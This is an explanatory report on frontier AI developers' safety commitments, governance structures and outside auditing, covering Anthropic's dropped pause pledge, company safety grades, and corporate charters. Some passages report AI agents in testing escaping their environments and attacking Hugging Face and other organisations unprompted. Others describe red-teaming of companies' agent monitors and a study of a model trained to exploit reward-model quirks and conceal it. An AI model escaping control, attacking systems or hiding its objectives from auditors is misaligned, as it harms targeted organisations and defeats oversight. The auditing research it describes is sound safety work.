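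- keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft, by people or by models
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- pursue ambitious research on security
- publish a Risk Report on all this, which at least one disinterested outside expert reviews

The second list describes what Anthropic thinks every developer should do. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by a major state nor insiders, including the chief executive, could steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself doesn't have dangerous goals. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

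Anthropic can therefore continue development after the threshold is crossed. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the Risk Report is good enough and whether to continue.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. It "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the pause would also have covered deployment. Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026.

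Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too unclear to do that.

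Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

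In the policy itself, Anthropic argued more generally that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

This argument is strongest if Anthropic's rivals are much less careful than it is. If they are nearly as careful, little safety is lost when they take the lead, and a pause at least gives the company that pauses more time to understand its own models. Outside reviewers have rated Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, only moderately lower on safety.

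Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, as long as it doesn't interfere much with business. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and explained why, before the pledge required it to pause. But a commitment to pause is supposed to matter when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment as that time approached.

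Anthropic had made smaller changes of the same kind before. In May 2025, the month its stronger security standard took effect, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In 2024, the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it changed the interval to six months. It said, plausibly, that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In both cases, though, Anthropic was free to lower the standard it had to meet.

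In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it is still free to pause development whenever it thinks it should. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification isn't a commitment that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to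 do so, but won't necessarily delay anything. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were so close in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a safe lead. To match careful competitors, Anthropic needs strong evidence about every one of them, and it concedes that it will often lack that information. Neither commitment to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are level and at least one is careless.

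If Anthropic thinks the AI industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, it promises to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the Risk Report.

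In April 2025, OpenAI added a more direct clause to its own framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. In a stag hunt, it makes sense to promise to cooperate if the other side does, and a company that can't keep an unconditional promise is more honest if it makes a conditional one. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else. If two careful companies both have one, a reckless release by a third can free both from their promises, and each decides for itself whether such a release has happened.

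### Nine companies' grades

Anthropic wasn't alone. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally near certain danger points, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For this index, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material and a survey that the companies could choose to answer. Some of the grades were:

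| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preventing the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a highly capable AI. It was the weakest area across the industry, even for companies that share a lot of information.

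The exact grades depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and three of them failed, so not responding may have lowered their grades, as it did in the White House study. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights, because their customers can build in the safety controls they need. But the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had the three highest scores in the White House study, which used a quite different method.

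### OpenAI's warnings and the Hugging Face attack

A framework is only useful if the developer tests its models carefully, even when a release date is close. In 2024, OpenAI faced criticism over its testing of GPT-4o. Before the launch, it had warned its own Safety Advisory Group that there would be limited time to analyse the results. The company replied that it had committed to allocating more time in future, according to the Sun Journal.

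In mid-2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents and that every developer should act as if this one had been its own.

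*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), published in the New York Times on September 29, reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. They were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to emails the reporters saw, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no additional security measures.

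The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), gives a fuller version of the New York Times story. It describes about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into or tried to break into organisations, including US government websites. It also reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. OpenAI's security chief at first reacted with scorn, then apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

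OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts on flaws that outside researchers find. He accepted that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its development. His reply defended OpenAI's procedures in general, while the employees' complaint was about how executives had answered one specific warning.

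Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told MIT Technology Review that the known hacks by its agents were accidents from a single period of testing in May and June, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (Newsroom America, 2026). He said they involved the same few models and the same flawed procedures, and that OpenAI had since abandoned those procedures and now monitored all its training runs. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again reached the internet without permission after it introduced new precautions. The Australian government also said that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system.

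If the New York Times describes the emails accurately, they are the clearest evidence yet of what the race models predict, because executives put the release date ahead of the extra care staff asked for. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, thinks the company's precautions were especially bad but that its rivals aren't much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that models escaped from tests.

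### Resignations and a public statement

Some employees left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (2026), a nonprofit, reported in *AISN #81* that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. So at least one of Coxon's former colleagues shared his concern about extinction but chose to stay.

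By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports the company's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and was well placed to compare what the company published with what it did.

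In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

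Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach in his September essay, arguing that if careful developers don't build the technology, people lose its benefits or authoritarian states end up controlling it. He says Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed. This argument explains why Anthropic is in the race, but outsiders can't learn from it what would make the company slow down on its own, as they could from the old pause commitment.

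### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the day the New York Times story appeared, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that he makes many of its day-to-day security decisions.

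The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

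The accord is voluntary and has no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration may later turn the promises into law.

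Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, apply to the right companies and let the public verify them. The accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two points. It covers frontier models, and it is fairly easy to tell whether a company has an external auditor and a board committee. It does much less to let the public verify compliance, because the auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord also sets no deadlines, so a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on it.

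The government may soon have its own information about AI incidents. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October and asked one of its officials, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report them.

### Which promises held

Companies have been most reliable about publishing documents and setting up procedures. These promises are easy to keep, and anyone can check whether a framework or a list of a model's capabilities exists. Companies have also kept some promises that took substantial work, as Anthropic did with its biological-weapons safeguards, though Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. The promises they backed away from were mostly ones that would have let rivals get ahead. These include the pledges to pause and the bans that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and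 Meta once had on military uses of their models. The AI Safety Index records that all four companies reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. To learn whether companies have kept promises about work outsiders can't see, such as guarding model weights and monitoring tests, the public has had to rely on leaks, accidents and the companies' own disclosures.

A company can still stop despite competition. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. With rivals so close, it risked losing ground. But the decision came after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, and a framework is meant to make a developer stop before anything like that happens.

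Even promises that companies later changed have been useful. Anthropic had put its promise to pause in writing and kept the old versions online, so anyone could see what it had removed. Companies' frameworks also gave lawmakers something to copy. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company can no longer stop publishing this just because a rival has.

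## Can a company's legal structure bind it to the public good?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the people who made the promise were free to change it. A company's charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and who chooses its directors, is harder to change, and courts enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to use their legal structures to protect their missions from their investors.

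### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Both companies are *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how PBCs differ from ordinary corporations. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

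Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and make a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board would therefore probably be within the law whether it released a risky model to keep up with rivals or held it back and lost billions.

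Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing price on November 20 as $88.91. At that price, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, so many investment funds could sue. Someone harmed by Anthropic's models could not bring such a case, though they might have other legal claims. The law also requires the company to report to shareholders on the public benefit every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have it audited.

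A company can also give up its PBC status. Musk's xAI started as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Its directors had to serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce that duty.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

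A leading rival that believed this promise would not need to cut its precautions to stay ahead of OpenAI, unlike the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed, and the Charter gives nobody else a right to enforce the clause. In 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI and outside reviewers graded its safety slightly higher, yet the two went on competing. OpenAI could reasonably say that neither was clearly ahead, as any company can in a close race, which is when the clause would help most.

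### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

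The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it had little control over what made the company valuable. That was mostly its staff, who could leave, and computers that Microsoft supplied. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that depended on the company staying intact.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the people most concerned about safety left. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares the episode with an earlier one at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 and accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent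 rights to sell there, and later spun off its ice cream business.

These cases show that people with formal control can lose to people who have money or can quit. They are weaker evidence that a board could never block a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the board fired him over a breakdown of trust, not over concerns about product safety. The directors also told the staff very little about their reasons. A board that showed its employees alarming test results might get much more support, particularly from those who were already worried.

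### What OpenAI's Foundation controls

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

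The Foundation's control doesn't depend on its 26%. It appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also set conditions before they agreed not to oppose the change:

- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model.
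- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, though he can observe its meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

The first condition is stricter than PBC law, which lets directors trade safety against profit. Public officials can also act if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, whereas the public cannot act if a PBC's directors balance the two poorly.

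The main weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members, who are unlikely to overrule themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business. Fried doubts that these directors are any more constrained than those of 2023, and he expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if the structure lowers its value when it goes public.

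Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its move away from its original nonprofit form. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). The new structure therefore stands, and the attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce the mission. A Fortune commentary (2026) argued that neither side had offered a good answer, because under both Musk's and Sam Altman's plans, safety would still depend on the right individual having good judgment.

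### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic started as a company with investors, so it had no nonprofit parent to protect its mission. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of share, Class T, which lets them elect directors but pays them nothing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect was to rise gradually. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors.

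Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people in office when Anthropic filed to go public, with a fifth seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
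- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the trustees made a career in technical AI safety. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that the trustees might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well but seemed less equipped to judge whether people could lose control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This expertise matters because the trustees' main power is to judge whether directors are overseeing the company well. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing states that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

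The Trust has also been slow to use its power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still vacant in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. So for more than four months he, not the Trust, had the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed.

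### What the share offering changed

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders a single Class F share, which they hold through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. The main groups now have these powers:

| Group | Share of general vote | Directors |
|---|---|---|
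| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four |
| Co-founders' company | 50.1% | Decides the other three |
| Holders of ordinary (Class A) shares | 49.9% | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Amazon, Google and other holders of Class N shares | None | None |

If most of the co-founders can't agree, their 50.1% of the vote goes the way the other shareholders voted. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so that outsiders couldn't replace the whole board at once.

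The offering also seems to have changed who can overrule the trustees. Previously, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried thought this "kill switch" made the structure workable, because trustees who feared removal would push the company towards its mission without going too far. But outsiders couldn't check how this power worked. loops found no such rule in Anthropic's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was secret.

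Since the offering, ordinary shareholders can't form even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic had planned a special class of shares to give employees tie-breaking votes on some questions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

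This protects the mission better from investors who want faster profits but less well from the founders, because the people who can help overrule the trustees now include the executives whom the trustees' directors supervise. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, also sits on the committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. Listed companies usually need independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board.

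### The windfall clause

An AI developer could also sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this *windfall clause* in a 2020 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Under brackets like those the proposal uses as an illustration, a company would owe nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. If world output is $120 trillion, the 1%, 20% and 50% rates start at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company that made $3 trillion would owe $370.8 billion, which is 1% of $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) plus 20% of $1.8 trillion ($360 billion).

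| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $3 trillion | $370.8 billion | 12.4% |
| $15 trillion | $3.67 trillion | 24.5% |

The proposal's main attraction is that signing costs almost nothing today, because no company has ever made a yearly profit of $600 billion. Companies may agree to share a fortune while none of them knows who will make it, and signing earns goodwill with staff and governments. The clause could also slightly reduce the incentive to race, because one company making $3 trillion would owe far more than three companies making $1 trillion each, which would owe $8.8 billion apiece. But the winner would still keep almost 88% of its profit.

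One objection is that a company could avoid paying by moving profits into subsidiaries that never signed, or by spending them on more computers. A careful contract could prevent some of this, but a court might struggle to collect from a company whose AI had made it more powerful than most governments. Critics also ask why a company should choose where the money goes when elected governments could tax it. The best answer is that taxes mostly stay in the country that collects them, while money paid under a clause could go to people everywhere. But a company might cite its clause to argue against higher taxes.

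No frontier developer has adopted a windfall clause in this form. OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary came closest. From 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed these caps. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the Foundation's 26% stake is worth more than the caps would have been. But if OpenAI becomes the most profitable company in history, the public loses, because the caps would eventually have sent nearly all further profit to the nonprofit.

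Anthropic has instead put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price. A windfall clause would have paid nothing so far. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, which is well below the first bracket even if all of it were profit. But at the top of the scale, a 5% claim on $3 trillion of profit is $150 billion, less than half of what the clause would take.

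Anthropic also has more freedom over its fund than a strict clause would allow. It can use the shares for gifts to nonprofits or to support its mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The co-founders, who own about 240 million shares each, have separately pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. If they follow through, the gifts will be very large, but the recipients will have no say in how Anthropic develops AI.

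### When money and mission conflict

Suppose Anthropic's testers found a serious flaw in a model shortly before its release, and fixing it would cost the company billions in lost sales. In an ordinary company, investors could threaten to replace directors who approved the delay, or a buyer could use the lower share price to attempt a takeover. Anthropic's directors don't have to worry about either. PBC law would also give them a good defence in court, and the Trust's directors could replace a chief executive who insisted on going ahead. At OpenAI, the Foundation's committee could block the release. The best argument for these structures is that they let leaders who want to be careful delay a release without losing their jobs.

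Suppose a rival is about to release an equally capable model. Executives might tell the board that delay would harm humanity by giving the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Directors who accept it can release the model believing that the mission requires it. The strongest argument against these structures is that they protect the mission from investors but let the people in charge decide what it requires. In a close race, those people can nearly always find a reason why it requires them to keep up.

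Financial pressure can also influence them without a shareholder vote. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The share offering raised enough to cover this, but longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, so Anthropic must grow very quickly to pay for them. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they supply the computers, and employees who own shares can leave if growth stops. According to Mowshowitz, the filing says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow down alone.

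Neither the Trust nor the Foundation is publicly known to have forced unwilling executives to give up a large profit for safety. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra began with its own researchers' concerns, so it doesn't show that the Foundation could have imposed the decision. The Trust may have influenced Anthropic privately, and its majority is too recent for a fair test. These structures probably help careful leaders resist investors, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect them to change how reckless leaders behave.

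Fan and Nguyen propose in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that corporate law require every AI startup's board to have an AI safety committee. OpenAI's Foundation already has one, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members when it filed were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The requirement would therefore matter most at companies without one. Committee members with other careers depend heavily on what the company's managers tell them, so even a committee that can stop a release needs someone independent to find out when a release should be stopped.

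## Can outsiders check what a developer is doing?

Customers, rivals and the public know even less about a developer's work than its board does. They would have to take less on trust if developers made claims that others could test.

### Claims that outsiders can test

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by nearly 60 researchers, defines a *verifiable claim* as a statement precise enough for evidence and argument to show how likely it is to be true. Someone who can see a developer's records could check the claim "We finished every test in our framework before any employee used this model", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. The researchers recommended ways to produce evidence for such claims, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents and more exact measurement of compute.

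What outsiders can check in practice depends on their access:

| Claim | How to check it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The released model refuses dangerous requests | Make many such requests | An ordinary account |
| The model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon | Test it with its safety filters off | A special version, before release |
| Training didn't reward deception | Examine the tasks, rewards and transcripts | Training records |
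| The model has no hidden objective | Search its behaviour, weights and training data | Weights and data, though no known method is conclusive |
| Monitors would catch a model misbehaving inside the company | Try to get past them | Internal systems and staff |
| A fifth of compute goes to safety research | Add up the computing records | Internal accounts, and an agreed meaning of "safety research" |
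| The company would delay a release if tests went badly | Look at what it did in similar cases | Emails, minutes and interviews |

Some of the harder checks have already been useful. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. METR reported that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. But outsiders can't verify the last claim in advance, however much access they have, because the company hasn't yet made the decision.

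Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Financial auditors have accounting standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, because researchers can't develop standards while relying on judgments they can't inspect.

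Anthropic has started to make its claims more specific. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the case, in eight claims, that its models won't cause a catastrophe through bad goals of their own. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators organise their work around claims like these and try to disprove them. This is an improvement, but "unlikely" is vague enough that two careful reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it supports the claim.

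### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and a new group of colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much an audit can establish. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time with limited access, much as the better outside testers already do. At higher levels, they see more confidential information, examine the company as well as its models, and rely less on what the company tells them. Level 4 means continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and that rival states could rely on in a treaty. The group recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. Nobody yet knows how to do everything the top levels require.

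The scale is useful because companies can describe very different exercises as "independent evaluation". Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model over the internet. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In June, METR (2026) had tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of what the model could do.

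METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Companies' customers could easily have got a different impression.

### A search for a hidden objective

The clearest evidence on how much access matters comes from an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

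Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks in *reward models*, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed quirk was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the quirks and trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would score highly, not just a collection of habits.

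Four teams tried to identify a model's objective without knowing how researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective within a few days. They searched the data for suspicious documents, used tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where it was less likely to withhold information. The fourth team could only send messages and read the answers, as a customer does, and did not find the objective.

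Only one team was in that position, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The search was also easier than a real one would be, because the teams had been told to look for something and the training data contained documents that described the quirks in plain English. Anyone planting a secret loyalty would try to keep such documents away from auditors.

Later work suggests that a failed search is even less reassuring. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent to investigate the same model. It identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled many investigations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for a test called *AuditBench*. Tools that produced good evidence on their own often didn't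 help an AI investigator that had to decide how to use them, and success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Auditors learn something definite when they find a hidden objective but much less when they find nothing, especially if they couldn't see the training data.

### What a finished model can't show

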